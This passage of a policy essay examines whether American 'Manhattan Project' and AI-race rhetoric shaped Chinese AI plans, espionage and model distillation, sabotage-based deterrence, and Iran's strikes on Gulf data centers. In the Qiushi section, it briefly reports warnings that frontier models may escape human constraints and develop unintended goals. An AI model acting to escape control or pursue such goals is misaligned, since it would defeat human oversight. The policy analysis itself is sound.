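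China's cabinet, the State Council, released *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) on August 26, 2025, a month after the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan with talk of a race for global dominance. The Chinese plan sets targets for the use of AI but none for how capable models should be. It calls for more than 70% of the relevant market to adopt the new generation of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The plan also gives provinces and ministries instructions in six fields, from science and industry to public services and global cooperation.

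A month is too little time for a foreign document to change a plan that ministries had already drafted. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, is a fairer test because officials had sixteen months to absorb the Commission's proposal and more than seven to absorb the Action Plan. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in its 2021 predecessor.

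The plan also mentions AGI. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, the planners say they will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". An online forum post announced this under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, though its author pointed out that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A reader replied that the Chinese term, which has a broader meaning, had been in the country's AI plans since 2017. Some American readers, like their Chinese counterparts, seem ready to infer a race from the other country's wording.

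*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, calls the AGI clause the plan's most novel addition on AI. It says the term had not appeared in a major national document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The clause's phrase "exploring pathways" implies no deadline or preferred method. The plan also calls for industry-specific models alongside general ones, and it gives far more space to robotics. American wording cannot have introduced the idea, because the Politburo had used the term more than a year before the Commission wrote its recommendation. It might have helped keep the clause in the plan, but so might ChatGPT, DeepSeek's models or the companies that wanted it there.

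It is harder to tell whether China has centralized its computing power. A state-led sprint would probably put a large share of the country's best chips to work on a few enormous training runs. The plan does extend a national computing network, but according to Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, its purpose is to send work to underused data centers. To meet official targets, local governments had built too many of these centers. The planners also want more firms to rent computing from large cloud companies, because only about 28% of Chinese organizations use the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States. These policies spread scarce chips among many users.

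Paul Triolo points to a clause that fits the sprint theory better, a call to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters. Such clusters could train frontier models, though the plan pairs them with measures to make computing cheaper for small firms. Triolo attributes the plan's harder tone to American export controls and investment restrictions, most of which came after officials had drafted the previous plan. Schaefer also sees the controls as the reason for the push to save computing power.

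Some of the plan's language is as warlike as Washington's. Chorzempa quotes its call to "storm heavily fortified positions" and its ambition to "win the strategic initiative", and he sees striking similarities with the American Action Plan. But Communist Party writing has used military metaphors for decades, so these phrases are weak evidence that Chinese planners were answering American rhetoric. An American who took them literally would make the mistake that Li accused Americans of inviting.

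### The Chinese crash program in chips

China has something close to a crash program for semiconductors. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was running "a Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips and the machines that produce them. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), dates the program's acceleration to two sets of American actions. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Biden administration then restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023.

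All of these measures came before the Commission's report, and none of them carried the Manhattan Project label. They have had large effects on the Chinese market for AI chips, where Nvidia held over 90% before 2023 and Chinese-made chips had about 41% by 2025. The new Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures", which Chan reads as directed mainly at chips. Chan's account of what the export controls provoked suits his advice that Washington should use them selectively and put more effort into its own industry, but the timing also supports his account.

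Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and care more about efficient models, wide use and robots. Spending is consistent with this. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan acknowledges that the gap also reflects scarcer chips and capital in China, so Chinese companies might spend much more if they could. A secret government program would not appear in these figures or in a published plan, just as the Manhattan Project did not appear in the budget Congress debated.

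Chinese technology policy also predates the American labels. In *Shooting the Suns* (2026), Nicholas Bequelin traces it to Mao's promise in 1957 to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States, and to Deng Xiaoping, who from 1978 made science the driver of China's modernization. He argues that constant talk of a race hides this history. Beijing would therefore have produced ambitious technology plans in 2025 and 2026 even if nobody in Washington had invoked the Manhattan Project. The plans also sounded more confident than a frightened government's would. Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese science planners had mostly worried about falling too far behind.

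### The science platform that "answered" Genesis

The case that looks most like a direct reply to the label is an AI agent for scientists that Chinese researchers unveiled on December 23, 2025, a month after Trump launched Genesis. The agent takes a request in ordinary language, splits the research into steps, books supercomputer time, runs simulations and writes up the results. It supports nearly 100 scientific workflows and, according to its operators, finishes in about an hour what used to take a day. The South China Morning Post reported the launch as a move against Washington's "AI Manhattan Project", and The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the story as *China launches super-powered AI science system*.

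Facts in the same article undercut its headline. The agent runs on the National Supercomputing Network (SCNet), which China started in 2023. The network's platform officially opened in Tianjin in April 2024, seven months before the Commission's proposal, and has since linked more than 30 computing centers. The agent can use those centers for nearly 100 kinds of research and launched only 29 days after Trump's order. The work was probably well under way before the order, and reporters probably used Genesis to frame it. Two scientists spoke at the launch, Qian Depei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cao Zhennan of a high-performance computing center. In the remarks the article quotes, both talk about changes in how scientists work, and neither mentions the United States.

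Officials could still have chosen the date or the publicity with Genesis in mind. The article also calls Genesis "Washington's answer" to China's AI+ plan, so it presents each government as responding to the other. An American official who read only the headline would think China had matched Genesis within a month, and might ask Congress for more money. Press coverage can strengthen the belief in an arms race in this way even if neither government is reacting to the other.

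### Qiushi on the intelligence explosion

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the fullest official-level statement on the dangers of AI. An essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI improvement, AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay appeared three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The journal's website repeated the warning in a digest eight days after the meeting, so it was more than a gesture for the summit.

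jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collects reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language the strongest on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Others noted that it may represent the journal's own view and that it does not ask anyone to slow down. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

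Qing Yuan criticizes the United States without naming it, in a passage on why global rules for AI are failing. The author blames geopolitical rivalry, along with slow negotiations, too many overlapping forums and weak enforcement. "Individual countries", the author writes, have made AI too much a matter of security, imposed round after round of export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In the author's view, this has reduced trust between the major powers and stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

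The complaint about overusing national security (泛安全化) resembles what political scientists call securitization, and it is the closest these high-level texts come to objecting to American framing. But the essay ties the complaint to export controls and excluded countries, and does not mention a Manhattan Project, a race for dominance or "Super Intelligence". Politeness before a summit may explain the omission, although the essay does attack export controls, which would have been a more awkward subject for the two presidents.

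Qing Yuan accepts that AI could escape control in an intelligence explosion but does not call for a race. Someone who fears that outcome might want to build advanced AI first, or might want rules that bind everyone. The author proposes starting with cooperation on uncontroversial subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and keeping AI under human control.

### What Chinese participants say in private

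Only one published account describes a Chinese participant blaming the American wording itself. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House released its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting told the group that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails.

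The mechanism is plausible. A Chinese official who wants stricter testing has to persuade colleagues who care about growth, and those colleagues can now quote the American government to argue that caution means losing. That argument would work even if none of them believed Washington was close to AGI. But the account is secondhand, the speaker is unnamed, and a Chinese participant at an international meeting has reason to blame American rhetoric when talking to American guests.

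Later policy doesn't suggest that safety advocates lost badly. According to AI Safety in China, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 had substantially more on safety than the previous one, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout an AI system's life. That year's government work report was the first to call for better AI governance. However, the specific risks named in the plan (data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches) were modest. The advocates might have won more in a calmer climate, but nobody can know what the Five-Year Plan would have contained without the Action Plan's opening line.

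No survey appears to have asked Chinese officials or executives what an American label made them believe, let alone varied the wording as Quek varied the cost of a threat. Existing interviews are mostly with foreigners who study China. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson spent two weeks questioning a dozen experts on China and AI. Such experts can describe Chinese policy well, but they cannot separate a minister's reaction to a slogan from his reaction to the chip controls and AI models that came with it.

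Some Chinese engineers feel caught in an AI race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about AI taking over the specialized programming he had spent years mastering. He reasoned that slowing down would be pointless because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The post went viral, and Irene Zhang translated it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu distrusted OpenAI and especially Anthropic, which he feared would keep the best AI for a small elite, and he wanted powerful models to be open and cheap. He did not blame the American government.

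Company leaders are also reacting to products. After Anthropic said in mid-2026 that its Mythos model was moving closer to improving itself, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). By November the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. This is the nearest thing in China to a race for superintelligence, but the companies in it are private firms trying to catch up with a competitor's model, and they would have much the same reason to hurry if Washington had never compared AI to the bomb.

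## Whether the label draws espionage, sabotage or attack

Chinese companies that want to catch up with an American model can build their own or take technology from American companies. Since 2022, a Google engineer has stolen designs for AI supercomputers, a hacker has got into OpenAI's internal messages, and, according to American agencies, six Chinese companies have trained models on the answers of American ones. Iran has also hit Amazon data centers. If crash-program language attracts spies and attackers, there should be evidence of it in some of these cases.

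### What a label could do for a spy or an attacker

A Manhattan Project label could help an intelligence service choose its targets. No service can watch every foreign laboratory, and an officer in Beijing who wants more people assigned to American AI has a better argument when the US government compares the work to the atomic bomb. The label would make a difference only if the service had been underrating AI.

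Publicity can also show spies who is doing the work and where. The Army kept Oak Ridge secret during World War II, whereas the Energy Department's anniversary fact sheet on Genesis announces a new supercomputer there and reports projects at hundreds of institutions, any of which might be easier to infiltrate than a national laboratory. But the department would publish most of this whatever it called the program, because it wants researchers to apply.

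The label may also make a civilian building look military. Under the law of war, an attacker may hit a civilian building only if the building contributes to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. A data center that runs banking software and chatbots doesn't obviously qualify. If the owner's government describes the work there as a race for global dominance, it gives an enemy who already wants to hit the building an excuse, and a more scrupulous enemy some reason to consider it a fair target.

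### Thefts from American AI companies

The best-documented thief is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google (not the Ding who wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream*). According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal cloud account from about May 2022 to April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

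In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official described the case as part of "today's high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence" and said Ding had stolen on behalf of China's government. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven theft counts. The evidence showed stealing that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

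The US government still treats the case as a matter of foreign policy. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Chinese public language played a part in Ding's plans. He told investors about the Chinese government's policies favoring AI, and he applied to a Shanghai "talent plan" with a promise to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. The policies came with funding, so someone with stolen designs could expect to find buyers. American talk of an AI race might also raise the price of stolen designs, by persuading Chinese investors that everything depends on AI. The Justice Department's account of the trial contains no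 sign that it did so for Ding.

Most of the recent accusations concern distillation, which requires only ordinary customer accounts and no break-in. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones, and that academics distill other people's (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distilling an American company's model to build a competing product violates that company's terms of service. Toner cites a report in which Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, from over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

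The day after Toner testified, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, released a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. Kratsios conceded that the copies can't match the originals' full abilities, but said they let foreign companies sell similar models for less. He said the administration would warn American companies, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The Washington Examiner's headline, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), described this as espionage, a word that also covers what Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

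The government gave far more detail in September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). According to the advisory, the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They used resellers that hide customers' identities and a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations", and whole teams shared premium subscriptions. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, which is a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders.

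The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. She also points out that distillation can't steal a whole model, because a developer can only use the model's answers as one ingredient in its own training. Toner relied on public information and the agencies may have had more, but their advisory contains some doubtful dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after that period, and DeepSeek had released R1 in early 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models.

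*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. The threatened policy was enough to provoke this warning without a slogan.

In a June 2026 report, the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). One group tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organizations in the United States. CrowdStrike's explanation is that China steals the AI it can't build fast enough. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarm about them. Its figure is China's share of attacks on the whole technology sector, and it doesn't measure how many of the hackers wanted AI or whether their number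 grew after any particular announcement.

### What the dates show

If the label attracted thieves, they should have made their plans after it appeared. The Commission proposed its Manhattan Project in November 2024.

| Case | When it happened | Relation to the Commission's proposal | What the thief or copier wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | May 2022 to April 2023 | Over, apart from a last download, a year and a half earlier | Designs for AI supercomputers |
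| Break-in at OpenAI | 2023 | About one to two years earlier | Information on how OpenAI develops its technology |
| DeepSeek's distillation | From late 2024 or before | About the same time | Reasoning and specialized skills |
| Moonshot AI's distillation | From mid-2025 or before | After | Software engineering and math |
| Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun | Late 2025 onward | A year after, about when Genesis began | Software engineering, reasoning and agent skills |

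Ding and the OpenAI hacker, whom Toner doesn't link to any government, both acted too early to have been responding to the Commission. But American politicians had been talking about a race since 2017, so the timing doesn't rule out that this older, vaguer talk influenced them.

The timing of DeepSeek's campaign is less clear. The NSA, CISA and FBI date it to late 2024, which could be just before or just after the Commission's report. But DeepSeek released V3 that December, about five weeks after the report, and a company could hardly have responded to the proposal by collecting the data and finishing a model of that size so quickly.

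Three more companies first appear in the record in late 2025, around the time that President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. The dates can't establish whether the launch prompted the copying, because American labs were releasing stronger models in the same weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that StepFun distilled, on the day Trump signed the order creating the mission. A copier who started that week might have been reacting to either event, although it's hard to see what a copier would have gained from the order.

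To judge whether the label draws espionage, the choice of targets is better evidence than the timing. The companies copied Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and switched to new versions as they appeared. Moonshot used Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, to train its Kimi K3 model, and by the middle of that year Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Palantir and Scale AI promoted the race story as loudly as anyone, yet neither appears on the agencies' lists of sources, because neither sells a frontier model. The lists also include small or old models such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-3, which nobody has compared to the Manhattan Project and which were presumably chosen because they were cheap.

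The companies with the best models also talk a lot about China, so this evidence doesn't cleanly separate the effect of capability from the effect of language. But the copying shifted from one model to the next when abilities improved, while the labs' rhetoric had changed much less.

None of these cases tests Genesis, because distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, and the victims were companies. The national laboratories were already prime targets when Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, and they hold weapons secrets, so a theft at Oak Ridge after November 2025 would by itself be weak evidence of the label's effect. It would be more useful to compare institutions that joined Genesis with similar ones that didn't. If hackers stepped up their attempts against only the members, publicity would be a likely cause, but investigators would still have to separate the effect of the Manhattan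 Project comparison from that of a published list of partners.

### The Manhattan Trap

An argument by Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap* implies that theft may make war less likely in an AI race. They start with two beliefs that advocates of racing hold, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either belief but ask what a rival would do if both were true.

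If the rival can spy on the American project, it steals the results and keeps pace, and the United States loses much of its lead. A rival that can't spy on the project faces permanent subordination and may attack before the Americans succeed. It could use cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centers and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would not risk a full nuclear war in reply. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on AI races in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

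Good security therefore reduces theft but raises the risk of attack. It may also concentrate the work in a few guarded places, which an enemy can destroy more easily. By this reasoning, the United States would be safer if its agencies failed to stop all copying of American models, at least while Beijing believes that the technology is decisive.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of the trap and reject them all. Rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Or rivals might feel confident enough of winning to leave the American project alone. That would require a very close race, in which the United States would have no spare time for safety.

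In this argument, nearly all the danger comes from the project rather than its name. A superintelligence program called "research infrastructure" would use as much electricity as one called a Manhattan Project, and a rival who discovered it might well find the modest name sinister. Katzke and Futerman think words matter somewhat, but they worry about talk of military dominance rather than the label. They quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the American dominance that followed the Soviet collapse. They argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

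The label might matter more if outsiders couldn't otherwise tell which project to fear. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) claims that a superintelligence project would need dedicated infrastructure that looks different from ordinary AI work. That is doubtful, because companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence also sell their models to the public and can use the same data centers for both purposes. A satellite photograph of a data center doesn't reveal its owner's ambitions. An official who calls it part of a Manhattan Project for AI tells outsiders what it is for, whether or not the description is accurate.

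Katzke and Futerman's model of the race also shows when a rival's beliefs would change its behavior. Two states choose whether to race or hold back. Each scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. As in Jervis's stag hunt, each does best to hold back as long as the other does.

Suppose a state thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. With these scores, a government would have to be nearly 90% sure that its rival was racing before it joined in, and a slogan is unlikely to make it that sure.

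Now suppose that a state left behind loses 20 points instead of scoring zero. Holding back is then worth 10p − 20(1 − p), and it beats racing only when p is above about 72%. A government whose confidence in its rival's restraint fell from 80% to 70% after months of race talk would switch from holding back to racing. The scores are illustrative in both versions, which differ in the penalty for losing. That penalty seems larger to a rival that believes an AI lead would be permanent.

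### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), three Americans, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a strategy based on the fear of attack. They argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they expected would typically lead to "extreme escalation". Schmidt and Wang had both warned Washington about losing to China, and Wang had run a newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war less than two months earlier.

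Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival controls and uses it or loses control of it. They therefore expect great powers to disable a project that gets too far ahead. They conclude that neither power should try for a monopoly, because each knows the other would do this. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike because the other could still destroy it in return.

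*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a very similar arrangement, a "threat of sabotage" regime, and suggests that it may arise by default. States could start with cyberattacks, then corrupt a rival's models, and in extreme cases destroy its data centers or disrupt its chip supply. But the threat alone might persuade governments to police themselves and avoid provocative projects, making sabotage unnecessary.

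Nuclear deterrence is easier to operate than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that promises to retaliate after a nuclear attack will have no trouble noticing one. Under MAIM, a government has to act before a rival's AI becomes dangerous, and it has to judge from outside when that will be. If it can't trust its measurements of the rival's AI, it has a reason to strike early rather than risk being late. Destroying a data center might not stop the rival's project, because engineers can keep copies of the model weights elsewhere and the researchers would still have their knowledge.

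Crash-program language looks most dangerous when a rival is ready to sabotage the project. A government that can't measure a rival's progress will look for other signs of it, and an official declaration is easy to see. In September 2026 Washington renamed all of AI "Super Intelligence". Chinese commentators mostly took this for domestic politics. If Beijing had been on alert to sabotage any American move toward superintelligence, officials there would have had to decide, perhaps quickly, whether Trump had announced one. Beijing would still fear the project itself, but the words would affect when it acted and how likely it was to make a mistake.

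A more basic criticism is that superintelligence may not be decisive. Supporters of the idea imagine an AI that finds every hidden missile submarine or runs a perfect missile defense, leaving a nuclear power unable to retaliate. In a 2025 RAND collection, James Fearon argues that rivals could defeat such systems with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Soviet engineers reached a similar conclusion about Reagan's missile shield once they had worked out decoys to use against it. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the AI race keeps its deterrent and has little reason to bomb a rival's data centers.

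*Triple Risk* answers that false fears of a disarming attack can still make a government quick to use force in a crisis. Fearon's countermeasures would do little to reassure leaders who already believe that the winner of the race will dominate forever.

### The argument that speed is safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. In "Racing toward clarity", an essay in the same RAND collection, she argues that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability. Other work, including *Triple Risk*, accepts part of the idea. AGI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions, so it could help prevent wars that start with a misjudgment. It could also help governments monitor arms control agreements.

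These benefits would come from working systems that leaders trusted enough to consult, not from calling the work a race. The problem for Kreps's case is the uncertain period beforehand, when one country may have a much better system while the other is still guessing what it can do. Building quickly might shorten that period, but it might equally widen the gap between the countries, and with AI improving by the month, a government could fall far behind before it understood what had happened. A leader who accepted her reasoning would want to build quickly but describe the work calmly, and perhaps tell the other side something about what the new systems could and couldn't do.

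Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect speed to have the opposite effect, because a country that pulls ahead gives its rival a motive for sabotage. The disagreement is mostly about whether the country that is behind would see a superior AI as a threat to its survival. Neither argument depends much on what a project is called.

### Iran and the data centers of the Gulf

Until 2026, attacks on data centers had been discussed only in theory. On February 28 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and in early March Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Experts believe they were the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

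Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the part such centers play in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". However, Iran seems to have missed the Bahrain site. An early report in Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that a drone that landed nearby damaged it, while the two Emirati sites were "directly struck".

The Pentagon runs some of its networks on the same commercial clouds that serve banks and ride-hailing apps. Several news organizations reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. It is not publicly known whether the three damaged sites handled any of this work.

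At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies more broadly. They called American information technology and AI companies "the main element in designing and tracking terror targets", in the translation that Quartz printed, and promised to hit a company facility for every further assassination in Iran. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists 18 names, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, but also Boeing, Tesla and JP Morgan. The list omits OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs most closely associated with the pursuit of AGI, which suggests that the Guards did not choose their targets from American speeches about the AI race.

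A few days later, on April 3, Guards spokesman Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video about Stargate UAE, the $30 billion data center campus that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abu Dhabi. TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that he threatened "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iran's civilian infrastructure. According to TechSpot, the video zooms in on an apparently empty patch of desert, switches to a night-vision view of the site, and shows photographs of the chief executives of Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

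The Guards boasted of finding a campus that OpenAI had publicly announced in May 2025. This is the best example of an enemy learning the names of a site and its partners from publicity. The publicity probably made the video more frightening, but the Guards didn't need it to make the threat, since anyone with satellite pictures can find a construction site of that size. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because the Guards had already hit commercial data centers and AI facilities increasingly support American military decisions.

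The Guards claimed new attacks on Amazon in Bahrain in July. In one statement, carried by NDTV, they called the target an "intelligence data centre" that supplied the American army with information. According to the same report, Tehran considers any facility in the Middle East that American forces use for strikes on Iran a legitimate target. On July 21 the Guards gave another reason, calling an attack their reply to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In September the Amazon sites in both countries were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

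Iran's stated grounds were thus military use, retaliation, or both. It did not mention a Manhattan Project or a race to superintelligence in any of these statements. Wartime statements are poor evidence of motive, and Iran may have just wanted to damage expensive American property within reach of its drones. That motive would not depend on how Washington describes AI either.

The attacks show that the physical part of MAIM is easier than it sounds. Data centers depend on outdoor cooling equipment and generators, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted that disabling some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. He expects more such attacks as AI becomes more important. But Iran hit data centers in small neighboring states during a war that had already begun, and those sites were used for services such as delivery apps, not for training a superintelligence. A Chinese strike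 on a data center in Virginia would start a war with a nuclear power, and we can infer little from Iran's choices in the Gulf about whether Beijing would take that risk.

The war itself bears on preventive attack more directly. The United States and Israel launched it over what they alleged was Iranian work toward a nuclear weapon. Iran had consistently called its nuclear program peaceful, but neither government believed it.

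## What the label does inside the country that uses it

Americans hear crash-program language more often than people in Beijing do, and some of those Americans decide what companies may release, whom laboratories hire and what Congress funds. The managers of the original Manhattan Project kept secrets from Congress as well as from Germany. Critics of the label worry that it could make similar secrecy seem reasonable for AI.

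### Securitization, step by step

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the main theory of how this happens in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They concluded that an issue such as migration or water supply becomes a matter of security only if someone with authority presents it as one and other people agree. They did not try to judge whether a given threat was real.

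Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call it a securitizing move when a speaker names something that must survive, usually the state or the nation, and says that a threat will soon destroy it unless the government acts. The move becomes securitization only if an audience accepts it. The speaker can then break rules that would normally apply, for instance by keeping a program secret from the legislature or imposing controls without a vote. They generally regarded securitization as a failure of ordinary politics and preferred issues to return to normal debate.

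The theory does not clearly identify the audience, so a researcher can mistake obedience for agreement. Another critic, the French scholar Didier Bigo, argued that officials often turn an issue into a security matter through routine work such as vetting, classification and databases. On that view, an obscure clause about who tests AI models could matter more than a president's speech.

For AI in the United States, the first step has happened. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. But much American race talk doesn't go this far. An official who wants the world to run on American technology is describing a contest for markets, which the country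 could lose without being destroyed.

### What the public accepts

Polls can show whether ordinary voters accept the threat, but few researchers have varied the wording to see how race language affects voters' views. The closest experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, for which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. In one part of the survey, everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read a short news article that urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, warned that the race could end in a catastrophic war, or combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity.

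On average, participants weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The article about staying ahead barely changed their answers. The plain warning about war lowered average support for military investment by only a fraction of a point on a five-point scale.

A patriotic argument for racing therefore had less effect than a warning against it. But Zhang and Dafoe gave the arms-race sentence to everyone, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without it. The experiment also didn't mention the Manhattan Project and took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

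*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later survey, asked people in seven countries what kinds of AI regulation they wanted. Those who saw AI as a high risk, and those who knew more about it, supported regulation more. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. If talk of an AI race had made opposing regulation a test of patriotism, ideology should have mattered. But the results pool all seven countries, which could hide an ideological divide in one of them.

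*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses an Ipsos survey from that January of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, to compare support for different military uses of AI. One explanation it considers is that people judge military AI much as they judge the chatbots and image generators they already know. If so, what politicians call a weapons program influences public opinion less than people's everyday experience of AI does.

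### The race as an argument against regulation

In American AI policy, companies and politicians have mostly used the threat from China to argue for fewer rules, although securitization usually suggests a government gaining power over private life.

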